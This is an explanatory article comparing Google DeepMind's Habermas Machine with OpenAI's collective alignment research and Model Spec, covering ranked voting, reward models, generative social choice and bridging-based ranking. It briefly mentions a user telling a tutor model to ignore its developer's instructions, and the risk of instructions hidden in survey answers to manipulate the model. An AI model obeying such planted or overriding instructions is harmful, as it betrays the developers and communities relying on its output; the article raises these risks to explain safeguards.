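# Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine and OpenAI's collective alignment work compared

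## How Google DeepMind and OpenAI came to ask the public

The Habermas Machine is an AI mediator that Google DeepMind built to help groups of people find common ground on social and political questions. Participants write down their opinions, and a system of large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) drafts a group statement, a short text that the whole group might endorse. The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who saw communication as the way to mutual understanding. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the system with 5,734 people and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Collective alignment is OpenAI's name for its research on gathering public views about how AI models should behave and using those views to shape its own models. The research grew out of a grant programme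 the company announced in 2023.

The two efforts differ mainly in purpose. DeepMind's researchers wanted a general tool for political deliberation. One of their sample questions is whether to lower the voting age to 16, and DeepMind has no say in what happens to the answer. OpenAI wanted advice about its own products, such as when a chatbot should offer emotional support, and it decides what to do with the answers.

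### Rules for a model

OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, the public document setting out how its models should behave, in May 2024. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) sorts the contents into broad objectives, rules and default behaviours, and gives examples. A model should refuse to give a user tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. Another rule, the "chain of command", settles whose instructions prevail when they conflict. If a developer has set up the model as a maths tutor that gives only hints, and a pupil tells it to ignore this and solve the problem, the model should keep to hints because the developer outranks the user.

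By 2026 the main division in OpenAI's Model Spec was between defaults and hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the hard rules are mostly prohibitions, aimed at catastrophic risks, physical harm and breaches of the law. A default is the model's best guess at what people want when they haven't given instructions. For example, a user can set aside the default against abuse by asking the model to make fun of him, but he can't set aside the rule against helping to build a bomb. Defaults matter because they govern every conversation in which the user has not asked for something else.

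The Model Spec affects OpenAI's models through training. In 2024 OpenAI intended to use it as guidelines for people working on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare several answers from a model and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores text by predicting how much people would like it. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. The guidelines therefore influence the chatbot's behaviour, though their influence is somewhat diluted. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models currently do, and it acknowledges that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the text.

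OpenAI staff write the Model Spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. The journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reported on the current version, dated 29 October 2026, in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. OpenAI has regrouped the guidance under faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It dropped most rules about style and left most of the others as defaults. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text close to the old one in philosophy and in practice. Other developers around the world have begun to publish similar documents, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues noted in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026).

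### Why a company would ask

Many of the choices in such a document have no correct answer that an expert could look up. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), the call that opened OpenAI's grant programme, lists some of them. Under what conditions may a model criticise a public figure? When a user asks for a picture of "a CEO", how varied should the people in the pictures be? Should a model behave by default like the median person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group? OpenAI argued that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions". It has since argued that more capable models will not solve the problem, because intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where a result is right or wrong, but cannot determine which trade-offs between values to make.

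OpenAI also had business reasons, which it has been fairly open about. In an April 2024 talk, OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Teddy Lee, a product manager on the Collective Alignment team, began with the principle that nobody should trust a small group to choose well for the rest of humanity. But he also said that public input makes people more willing to use the technology and lowers the risk of severe legislation, and that a model will sell better in local markets if it suits local values, even in the bedtime stories it tells.

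Lee also distinguished four things that people mean by "democratising" AI: letting more people use it, as with a free version of ChatGPT, letting more people build with it, sharing the profits, and sharing the decisions. He considered the last the most important, since whoever makes the decisions can withdraw the free version. Collective alignment is an attempt to share decisions, but the 2023 call was a modest one, because OpenAI stated that the results were not, "at least for now", meant to be binding. OpenAI also warned applicants against "participation washing", or consultation for show. That warning applies to the company too, because some of the benefits Lee described would come as much from appearing to consult the public as from doing so.

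### The trilemma and the tools

Public deliberation about the rules of an algorithm is older than chatbots. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the United States changed its system for allocating kidneys for transplant. In the early 2000s the system took account of time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient stood to gain. Critics objected that it was unfair to the elderly and ignored medical urgency. Patients, doctors and advocates debated it over 20 years and many rounds of consultation. The resulting algorithm weighs ten variables, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

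A citizens' assembly does the same thing on a smaller scale. The organisers select a group that resembles the population, often by lottery. The members learn about an issue, discuss it and recommend a policy. The method produces considered opinions and gives each member equal standing, but it takes a lot of the members' time and leaves out nearly everyone in the population.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that any democratic process tends to secure two of three goals at the expense of the third: participation (as many people as possible take part), political equality (each person's voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think the issue through and hear the other side). A national vote has participation and equality, but voters don't have to deliberate. An open online forum offers participation and deliberation, but organised interests and people with time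 to spare dominate it. A citizens' assembly has equality and deliberation without mass participation. This trilemma is a practical tension rather than a theorem, so new technology might ease it. OpenAI asked for all three goals in 2023 when it defined a "democratic process" as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and decides on an outcome by a transparent method.

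Online opinion platforms were an earlier attempt to ease the tension. On Polis and Remesh, participants submit short statements and react to the statements of others, usually by voting. Software then groups people who vote alike and picks out the statements that unite or divide the groups. Thousands of people can take part. Tessler and Evans's team think the weakness of this software is that it processes votes but makes little use of the reasons people give. Two people may reject the same statement for opposite reasons, and their votes will look the same. Language models can process those reasons, and both DeepMind and several of OpenAI's grant holders tried to use this ability.

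Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. Its main lesson for a newcomer is that the method of counting can change the winner. For example, nine people might choose among three possible rules for how a model handles medical questions: it refuses (A), gives general information and suggests seeing a doctor (B), or answers without restriction (C).

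| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 2 | B | C | A |

If only first choices count, A wins with four votes and B comes last. Ranked voting uses the whole ordering. Five of the nine prefer B to A, and six prefer B to C, so B beats each rival in a head-to-head contest. For anyone looking for common ground B is the obvious choice, and a simple vote would have thrown it out. (Head-to-head results can also run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Different ranked methods break the circle in different ways.)

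Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Tessler and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a method that adds up strengths of feeling assumes that one person's "strongly" equals another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. Inclusive.AI, one of OpenAI's grant teams, by contrast let participants spread voting tokens over many statements. It found that people considered a method fairer and more democratic when it showed intensity and also gave everyone an equal say. Both positions can be right, since a method can seem fair to honest voters and still be easy to game, but a designer has to trade off showing intensity against discouraging exaggeration.

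The Habermas Machine combines ranked voting with a reward model. An ordinary reward model predicts what raters in general would like, but DeepMind's personalised reward model uses what one participant wrote to predict how that person would rank new statements. With these predictions, the system can hold a simulated election among many drafts before anyone sees any of them.

### Two programmes in the same years

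DeepMind researchers described a predecessor of the Habermas Machine in 2022. In April and May 2023, DeepMind ran its virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population. OpenAI published its call for grant applications on 25 May 2023, and the DeepMind results did not appear in *Science* until October 2024, so neither programme can have started as a response to the other's published results. But there was some contact between them. OpenAI's call thanked several people, including Michiel Bakker, the second author of the *Science* paper. The call also listed Polis among the projects that had inspired OpenAI.

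OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each. Each team had to build a prototype, test it with at least 500 participants, publish a report by 20 October 2023 and release its code under an open-source licence. OpenAI planned to select the teams in July, so they would have about three months. Teams could choose from OpenAI's list of questions about model behaviour or write their own on the same subject. The company said it cared less about the answers than about finding better ways to reach them.

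OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. Its employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose the ten teams, whose members came from 12 countries and from fields including law, journalism, peace-building and machine learning. One team used panels of experts to judge specific cases, much as courts build up case law. Another built a chatbot that drew out the values behind people's opinions. Two more, working on generative social choice and on collective dialogues, looked for statements that could represent a divided population. Their work is the best documented link to the questions DeepMind was studying.

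In January 2024, OpenAI published its findings in *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). Several of them complicate the use of surveys to set a model's rules. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a single survey may capture only a temporary view. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were also more supportive of how AI models behave, so a company that recruits online will tend to get favourable views of its models. Most teams struggled to reach people with limited digital access, partly because of the tools. The team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing discussions in Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon because speech recognition software handled those languages poorly.

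Disagreement was the other hard problem. A small group with intense views could lose every majority vote and end up with a rule it strongly opposed. More generally, OpenAI saw a tension between reaching a consensus and representing the range of opinion. Some participants were also nervous about the use of AI in writing policy and wanted to know when and how organisers were using it.

Along with these lessons, OpenAI announced a Collective Alignment team of researchers and engineers, which Reuters' *OpenAI team to focus on democratic processes for artificial intelligence software* described as a continuation of the grant programme. The team was to build a system for collecting public input on model behaviour and encoding it in OpenAI's models. It was also to keep working with outside advisers and the grant teams, including on pilots of the grant teams' prototypes. Lee contrasted Collective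 Alignment, which took up the question of which humans' intent AI should follow, with OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to make AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent.

OpenAI next reported public input in February 2025, when *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) disclosed pilot studies with around 1,000 people, each of whom reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Early findings had led to some changes in the Model Spec, though OpenAI did not specify which, and it conceded that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Its account mentions no discussion among the participants, so by the company's own 2023 definition this was public input without deliberation. In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, with a fuller account of what it changed.

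It is unclear whether the team still exists as a separate unit. In *Collective alignment* (2025), its report on the survey, OpenAI called collective alignment a "research effort" and named contributors but did not mention a Collective Alignment team. The work continued into 2026. In January, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released a dataset of the criteria that survey participants had written for good and bad answers. Tyna Eloundou, who had co-written the 2023 call and the 2024 lessons, was a co-author. In March, OpenAI wrote that it was still investing in collective alignment.

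The programme continued after two pieces of news in February 2026 that are easy to misread as its end. Zoë Hitzig, the first-named author of the dataset, resigned from OpenAI that month, but her stated reason was the arrival of advertisements in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* revealed the closure of a seven-person team, separate from the programme, that promoted the company's mission. When OpenAI released the new Model Spec in October 2026, it again asked the public where they disagreed.

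## The Habermas Machine and its tests in the UK

### One round

In a session with the Habermas Machine, a group of about five people worked through three questions in about an hour. The members never talked to one another. Each wrote to the machine in private, and the machine sent its responses to the whole group. Mediators call this caucus mediation. One advantage, as Tessler and colleagues noted in 2026, is that people may be franker when nobody in the group can judge them for their views.

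Before and after the session, participants rated their agreement with a plain statement of each issue, such as "Taxes are too high", on a seven-point scale. After the first rating, they had five minutes to write an opinion on each question. These opinions averaged 65 words and usually gave reasons as well as a position.

The machine consists of two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The larger one reads the question and all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, the personalised reward model, reads one member's opinion and one candidate statement and scores how much that member would agree with the statement. For a group of five, this produces 80 scores, which the system converts into a predicted ranking for each member. A voting rule called the Schulze method then combines the five rankings to pick a winner.

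The system runs this simulated election several times to give the group several winning statements to choose from (usually four, according to the blog post *Habermas Machine*). The members rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's favourite. Each member then writes a private critique of it. The machine uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to draft revised statements, which the members rank. Finally, each member chooses between the first winner and the winning revision. The members' real votes decide every stage, but they vote only on drafts selected using predicted votes.

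In one sample round, which the blog post retells from the study's supplement, participants discussed whether voting should be compulsory. The statement that won the first vote leaned against compulsion and suggested that the government find other ways to raise turnout, which none of the participants had proposed. Four of the five ended up against fining people who don't vote, and one still dissented. A mediator that can add an idea has more influence than one that only summarises, even if the group is free to reject the idea.

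DeepMind trained both models on the responses of 2,473 earlier participants. The larger model learned from statements that people had rated as high in quality, and the reward model learned from pairs of statements in which a person had ranked one above the other. The reward model uses a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, to convert the gap between two scores into the probability that the person prefers the higher-scoring statement. A gap of zero means 50%, and a gap of one means about 73%. The reward model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model that had instructions but no special training for the task. Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so the result is better evidence of the value of the training data than of what current models could do.

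### Counting the predicted votes

If one draft beats every rival head to head, the Schulze method elects it, as the compromise rule did in the earlier example about medical questions. Suppose a group of five ranks three drafts. Two members rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B has the fewest first places, but it wins because it beats both A and C by 3 to 2.

When head-to-head results form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories and gives each chain the strength of its weakest victory. Suppose nine people prefer A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5, so A ranks above C. A also ranks above B, and therefore wins, because its direct victory over B has a strength of 7 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of 5.

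DeepMind picked the method for another property, "independence of clones", which means that adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't split its vote. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) proves that the method has this property. It matters because all 16 drafts come from one model, and DeepMind took no special steps to make them diverse beyond ruling out exact repeats. If only first choices counted, five versions of a popular draft could divide its supporters and let an unpopular one win.

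The machine's predecessor counted differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also had one model draft 16 statements and another predict each member's reaction. But they treated the predicted scores as amounts of satisfaction that are comparable between people, and combined them with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into a score for the group:

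W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores, and α sets how much weight the formula gives to the least satisfied member. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian choice. When α is 1, the geometric mean is used instead. As α grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score in the group. Choosing the draft with the highest such score is called the Rawlsian rule, after the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. If one draft scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and another scores 5 with everybody, the first has the higher average but the second would be chosen under the Rawlsian rule.

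Bakker and colleagues found no measurable change in a group's average or lowest rating when they switched between welfare functions, perhaps because drafts chosen for their average appeal already reflected dissenters' views. The case for moving to ranked ballots was mainly one of principle.

The later system also added the critique round. In 2022 the process ended after participants rated the statements. The earlier team compared the model's statements with individual participants' opinions, and people preferred the best machine statement to the best opinion 65% of the time. This was a fairly easy test, because nobody had written the opinions as compromises. In a more telling test, the team secretly left some members' opinions out of the drafting. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less on the seven-point scale than the others did, but rated the quality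 about the same. So the model was using what people had written, rather than just producing agreeable prose.

### Against human mediators

For the *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues tested the machine against human mediators. They recruited 75 groups of six, 439 people in all, and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

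This is a modest lead over mediators who were ordinary participants, not professionals. They had been trained to write group statements, although the blog post describes them as untrained, and they could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The experiment left out the critique phase, so it compared only first drafts. Both the human mediators and the machine might have done better if they could have revised their statements after reading the group's objections. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, which helped their ratings. Participants still endorsed them more strongly after adjusting for length.

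A panel of 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions judged the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. In the paper's one-page summary, Tessler and colleagues also say the machine scored higher on "perceived fairness", but in the main text they report no statistical difference on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority view or was polarising. By "perceived fairness" they may have meant the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a statement can be free of its writer's bias and still summarise the group badly. The main text is more reliable because it gives the result for each question. Later work, such as *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), has nonetheless repeated the summary's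 version.

Participants had been told that an algorithm generated the group statements, and their opinion of it may also have affected their ratings. In a letter to *Science*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argued that people may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without understanding the design choices behind it (summarised in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*).

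### Critiques and convergence

The largest experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, divided into three cohorts. In the final vote, between 64% and 68% preferred the revised statement to the first one. People might have favoured the revision because it came later and they had put work into it, so DeepMind ran a test with 245 new participants. All of them wrote critiques, but the machine used the critiques for only some of the statements they then ranked. The statements that drew on the critiques still ranked higher, even after an adjustment for length.

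The same experiments measured whether people changed their minds. DeepMind's measure, group agreement, is the gap in percentage points between the shares of a group on each side of an issue. In a group of five split three to two, it is 20. If one person in the minority joins the majority, it rises to 60. Across the three cohorts, group agreement rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first cohort rose from 23% to 39%.

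In the surveys after each round, participants reported a shift towards the group's opinion 30% of the time and no change 60% of the time. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of their current view, evidently including some rounds in which they reported no change.

To check whether reading other people's views would produce the same effect without a mediator, DeepMind had 372 people in 75 groups read and rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their group agreement did not change, which is good evidence that exposure alone was not enough. The paper's summary says these participants "directly exchanged views", but the test is not a comparison with ordinary discussion because they couldn't reply to one another or ask questions. They also had no critique phase.

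The convergence also doesn't seem to depend on the mediator being a machine. In an exploratory analysis of the human-mediator experiment, DeepMind found that groups also converged in the rounds where the human's statement had beaten the machine's. That experiment had no critique phase, so critiques can't be essential to the effect. The most likely explanation is that people move closer when they see an acceptable statement of their shared position. If so, the machine's practical advantage is that it writes such a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

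It is harder to say whether this amounts to deliberation. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that the rankings are consistent with participants having engaged with opposing arguments and reasoned their way to agreement, but also with the machine having found wording vague or pleasant enough for everyone to accept. The experiments can't fully distinguish between these explanations. In a talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler accepted that the approach is "minimally deliberative".

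Researchers can measure the quality of discussion more directly than the UK tests did. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a study of 1,173 Americans in 391 small-group deliberations. Some first examined their own views with a chatbot that did not steer them towards any answer. Their groups then scored higher on the Discourse Quality Index, a measure of the quality of deliberation, than groups without this preparation, though the gain was fairly small at 0.31 standard deviations. The result can't be applied to the Habermas Machine, because Revel's chatbot prepared people to talk to one another, whereas the Habermas Machine replaces that conversation.

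### How much weight the minority had

A mediator could raise agreement by writing whatever the majority wants. To check whether the machine did this, DeepMind used a language model that converts text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. For each question, the researchers drew a line between the numbers for "yes, I agree" and those for "no, I disagree", and placed every opinion and group statement along it. They could then estimate how much the minority's opinions moved a group statement towards their side.

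Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight in the first statements was proportionate, at 0.29, and rose to 0.36 in the revised statements. DeepMind's explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the objectors. People's own views nevertheless tended to move towards the majority. Majorities grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while minorities grew in 20% to 26%, and average ratings shifted towards the majority's position.

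The measure is crude. Positions along the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in people's own ratings of the issues. They also indicate which side a text leans towards, and a text can lean towards the minority without giving any of the minority's reasons. The outside judges therefore provide a useful check, and they found no difference between human and machine on including the minority view.

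### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online crowdsourcing platform, where researchers take whoever signs up, so *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* is wrong to call all 5,734 a representative sample. For the virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation that helps run such assemblies, recruited a group of 200 people that matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for one hour a week over three weeks and used the machine in small groups, as in the other experiments. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, so DeepMind could see whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

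On five of the nine they did, as the share of participants who agreed with each proposition shows.

| Proposition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The UK should try to reduce its prison population | 60% | 75% |
| The UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| The UK should encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| The UK should raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| The UK should reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

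The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum and weaker for the other three. Opinion on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the increase could be due to chance.

All five shifts went towards agreement with the proposition, which could also have happened if the machine tended to write statements favouring "yes". DeepMind tested for this and found no significant link between how often a group's statements leaned towards "yes" and how many of its members moved that way, though the test could have missed a weak link. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so it is unknown how far opinion would have shifted if similar people had spent the hour thinking about prisons by themselves.

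The sessions also left out the stage at which a citizens' assembly normally hears from experts and gathers facts. Participants could learn about asylum policy during the sessions only from one another's paragraphs and the machine's rewriting of them. Because the machine doesn't check facts, high endorsement isn't evidence that a group statement is accurate. If a group starts with a false belief about the number of asylum seekers, the statement may repeat it, and members may still strongly endorse the statement.

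DeepMind's researchers used a language model to generate thousands of questions from 175 examples, then kept about 5,500 after removing those likely to provoke offensive comments. The results therefore cover contentious issues in British public policy but probably not the most inflammatory ones. Tessler and colleagues see no reason why the findings should be specific to the UK, but they did not test the machine elsewhere.

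They also did not test it on groups of more than about five. In the *Science* paper they present newer language models, which could read a thousand opinions at once, as a route to deliberation on a much larger scale. By 2026 Tessler and colleagues were more cautious, and warned that a system seeking the endorsement of a large and varied group might produce short, bland statements. They also pointed out that the machine relies on people being sincere. The UK participants had little reason to misstate their opinions, because no law or budget depended on the result. People with a stake in a real decision might exaggerate or lie to pull the statement their way, and the reward model would then predict their votes from opinions they don't hold.

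## Two methods OpenAI funded: generative social choice and collective dialogues

Generative social choice, which a mostly Harvard team developed with an OpenAI grant, can avoid a bland group statement by producing a slate, a short list of statements chosen to represent the range of views in a population. The statements may contradict one another. Collective dialogues, from a grant team led by Andrew Konya of the opinion platform Remesh, instead look for agreement among hundreds of people and across groups that often disagree.

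The Harvard team had links to DeepMind's work. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) named the Habermas Machine's 2022 predecessor as a source of inspiration, and David Parkes, a member of the team, later co-wrote DeepMind's *Science* paper.

### Building a slate

Ordinary voting needs a fixed list of options. The 2016 Brexit referendum offered two, so voters couldn't pick an arrangement in between, even if more of them would have liked it. A language model can write options that nobody listed and predict how people would rate them. Fish and colleagues turned these two abilities into two "queries":

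- The discriminative query takes one person's survey answers and a statement, and predicts how that person would rate the statement.
- The generative query takes a group of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r equals the size of the group, the statement has to suit even the least satisfied member. If r is 1, it only has to delight one person.

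A greedy procedure, which takes the best available step each time and never revises earlier ones, then builds the slate. With n people and k statements, each statement represents n/k people. In each round, the generative query produces a statement that some n/k of the remaining people would rate highly. The procedure adds it to the slate, uses the discriminative query to find the n/k people who like it most, and removes them from the pool. It repeats this with the remaining people until the slate is full.

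The aim is balanced justified representation, a fairness condition under which a slate can't ignore any like-minded group large enough to deserve a statement. To check it, match every person i to one statement m(i) on the slate, giving each statement an equal share of people (up to rounding). Write uᵢ(s) for person i's rating of statement s. The slate passes if there is a matching for which no group G, statement s and rating t meet all three of these conditions:

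- |G| ≥ n/k (the group is large enough to deserve a statement)
- uᵢ(s) ≥ t for everyone in G (they all like s at least this much)
- uᵢ(m(i)) < t for everyone in G (they all like their own statement less than this)

Suppose ten people need a slate of five statements, so each statement represents two people. Six people hold view X and four hold view Y. Each person rates statements for their own view 1 and statements for the other view 0. In the first round, the query might return an X statement, and two X people then leave the pool. Whatever the order of the later rounds, the final slate has three X statements and two Y statements.

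A slate with two X statements and three Y statements would fail. The two X statements can be matched to only four of the six X people, so the other two people must be matched to a Y statement, which they rate 0. Two people are enough to deserve a statement, and both would rate another X statement 1. Without the requirement that statements be matched to equal shares of people, even a slate with one X statement and four Y statements would pass, because all six X people could be matched to the single X statement.

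If the ten people had to settle on one text, the Schulze method would choose an X statement by six votes to four, and the Y camp would not be represented. The slate represents both camps but leaves their conflict unresolved. A company that has to write one rule learns from the slate how many people are on each side, but must still choose between them.

Balanced justified representation can even rule out compromise statements. In an example from Fish and colleagues, two people choose a slate of two statements. Each has a favourite that they rate 3 and the other person rates 0, and both rate two compromise statements 2. Only the slate of two favourites satisfies the condition. The Habermas Machine would look for a compromise, because it has to produce one statement for everybody.

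### From perfect queries to GPT-4

Fish and colleagues proved by contradiction that the greedy procedure always satisfies balanced justified representation if both queries are perfect. If it did not, there would be a large enough group whose members all rate some statement s at t or higher but all end up with statements they rate below t. At the start of the round in which the first member left the pool, the whole group was still there, so the query could have returned s. The statement it did return must therefore have had at least n/k people rating it t or higher. The people who left in that round were the ones who rated it highest, so the first member left with a statement they rated at least t, which is a contradiction.

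The proof needs a generative query that searches every possible statement, which no language model can do. The query also has to process the views of everyone still in the pool, which is a problem for a national consultation. If it can process only an eighth of the participants at a time, the number of queries needed for a guarantee can grow exponentially with the population. The team avoids this by assuming that people's opinions have limited complexity, for instance that they vary along only a few dimensions. Random samples are then enough, and they don't have to grow with the population.

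For the March 2025 version of the paper, the researchers tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answers the queries, using a survey of 100 Americans about abortion. Each participant had rated five statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers hid one rating at a time and had the model predict it from the person's written answers and other four ratings. The average error was 0.93 points. When two true ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It did almost as well (83.3%) when both ratings were of the same statement, so it was distinguishing between participants and not just identifying popular statements.

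The generative query was harder. GPT-4o could write a good statement for like-minded people but had trouble identifying who was like-minded. An earlier version of GPT-4, given a large and varied group, tended to produce "milquetoast" statements, much as Tessler and colleagues later feared a scaled-up Habermas Machine would. The team therefore used conventional clustering software to find the groups, had the model write several candidate statements, and used the discriminative query to pick the best. Nobody can list every possible statement, so how close the chosen one came to the best possible is unknown. Newer models should answer both queries better, and the proof would not have to change.

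### Two pilots

The November 2023 version of the paper reports a pilot on how far chatbots should personalise their answers. The team surveyed 100 US residents, generated a slate of five statements, and asked 100 new people to rate each one. They then matched each statement to 20 of the new people, fitting the ratings as closely as possible. Of the 100 new people, 93 felt that their statement captured their opinion "mostly" or "perfectly".

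This test was fairly easy because four of the five statements called for privacy or for user control over data, which few people oppose. Four of the seven dissatisfied people didn't trust chatbot companies to respect privacy choices or keep data safe, and a rule about user consent does little to address that worry. Others thought the benefits of using all the available data outweighed the risk to privacy.

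The March 2025 version reports a different pilot, on abortion, in which 84 of 100 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented. These were the top two of seven levels, and abortion divides Americans far more than privacy does, so the result is stronger even though the number is lower.

The researchers also used statements from a comparison slate by GPT-4o to look for groups with a valid complaint. With 100 people and five statements, a group needs 20 members to deserve a statement. The largest group that would have given one of the GPT-4o statements the top rating, while rating their own lower, had five members. The comparison slate did worse, with a largest group of nine, but neither slate failed. A statement on neither slate might still have united 20 people.

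For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants also propose their own statements and vote on them alongside the slate. Organisers would adopt the slate only if none of these statements revealed a neglected group. This check would also limit the damage if someone hid instructions to the model in a survey answer, a risk the pilots did not address.

### When the queries are wrong

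The original proof fails if a query makes any mistake. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that allows for mistakes of limited size. It assumes that predicted ratings are never wrong by more than β points, and that the generative query always finds a statement with at least a fraction γ of the support that the best one would have. Under these assumptions, no group at least 1/γ times the normal size can have a valid complaint in which every member rates their own statement more than 2β points below the level that they would all give the alternative. For example, if β is 1, γ is 0.8 and a group would normally need 20 members, the guarantee covers only groups of 25 or more, and only gaps of more than two points. The full theorem also covers errors in judging a statement's length and appeal.

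Two points are a lot on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 can't stand in for β, because β is the largest error the model ever makes, which is unknown. The theorem shows that small errors do limited damage, but it doesn't certify any particular slate.

The follow-up also replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one sentence for each would mislead readers. With a 100-word limit, the new condition gives the majority's opinion about 90 words.

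The team built a system called PROSE on these ideas and tested it on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from an online consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's slates scored between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 6 on average, against 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods, and 14 of the 16 comparisons were statistically significant. GPT-4o, rather than people, scored the slates, using a different and more expensive prompt from the one PROSE used. Boehmer and colleagues report that the two sets of predictions correlated only weakly, which made the scoring more independent. The weak correlation is also a reason for doubt, since both prompts were meant to predict the same people's preferences and at least one must have done so badly.

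### Collective dialogues

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues describe a process meant to produce policies that most people in every major social group would support. They tested it by writing three sets of rules for AI assistants.

Each run began with 250 to 300 people, recruited to resemble the US population, in a text discussion on Remesh. They read background material, wrote answers to open questions and voted on one another's answers. Nobody can vote on hundreds of answers, so software predicted the missing votes. (All three methods, then, depend on predicted preferences at some stage.)

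The team then applied bridging-based ranking, which orders statements by their support across groups that usually disagree, not by total support. If a₁(s) to a_N(s) are the shares of N groups that agree with statement s, its score is the lowest of them:

b(s) = min{a₁(s), a₂(s), …, a_N(s)}

Each answer's score is the percentage who agree with it in the group where agreement is lowest. The groups were based on characteristics such as age, gender, religion, race and party. Suppose 90% of Democrats, 85% of independents and 40% of Republicans agree with one answer, while 65%, 62% and 60% agree with another. The first probably has more supporters, but the second ranks higher because it scores 60% and the first scores 40%. DeepMind tried the same Rawlsian rule in 2022, but applied it to individuals instead of groups.

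GPT-4 drafted policy clauses from the highest-ranking answers. Each clause's score was how well the closest answer supported it, multiplied by that answer's bridging score. GPT-4 typically produced 30 or 40 clauses, and the organisers picked 7 to 15 to show to experts. When doctors pointed out that "trusted sources" was undefined, for example, the team added a ranking from the guidelines of medical societies down to the opinions of individual doctors. A second group of 250 to 300 people criticised the revised policy, and the organisers changed it again. Finally, 1,000 new people read arguments for and against the policy, then voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

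Each run took about two weeks.

| Rules for AI assistants on | Participants | Cost of recruiting them | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
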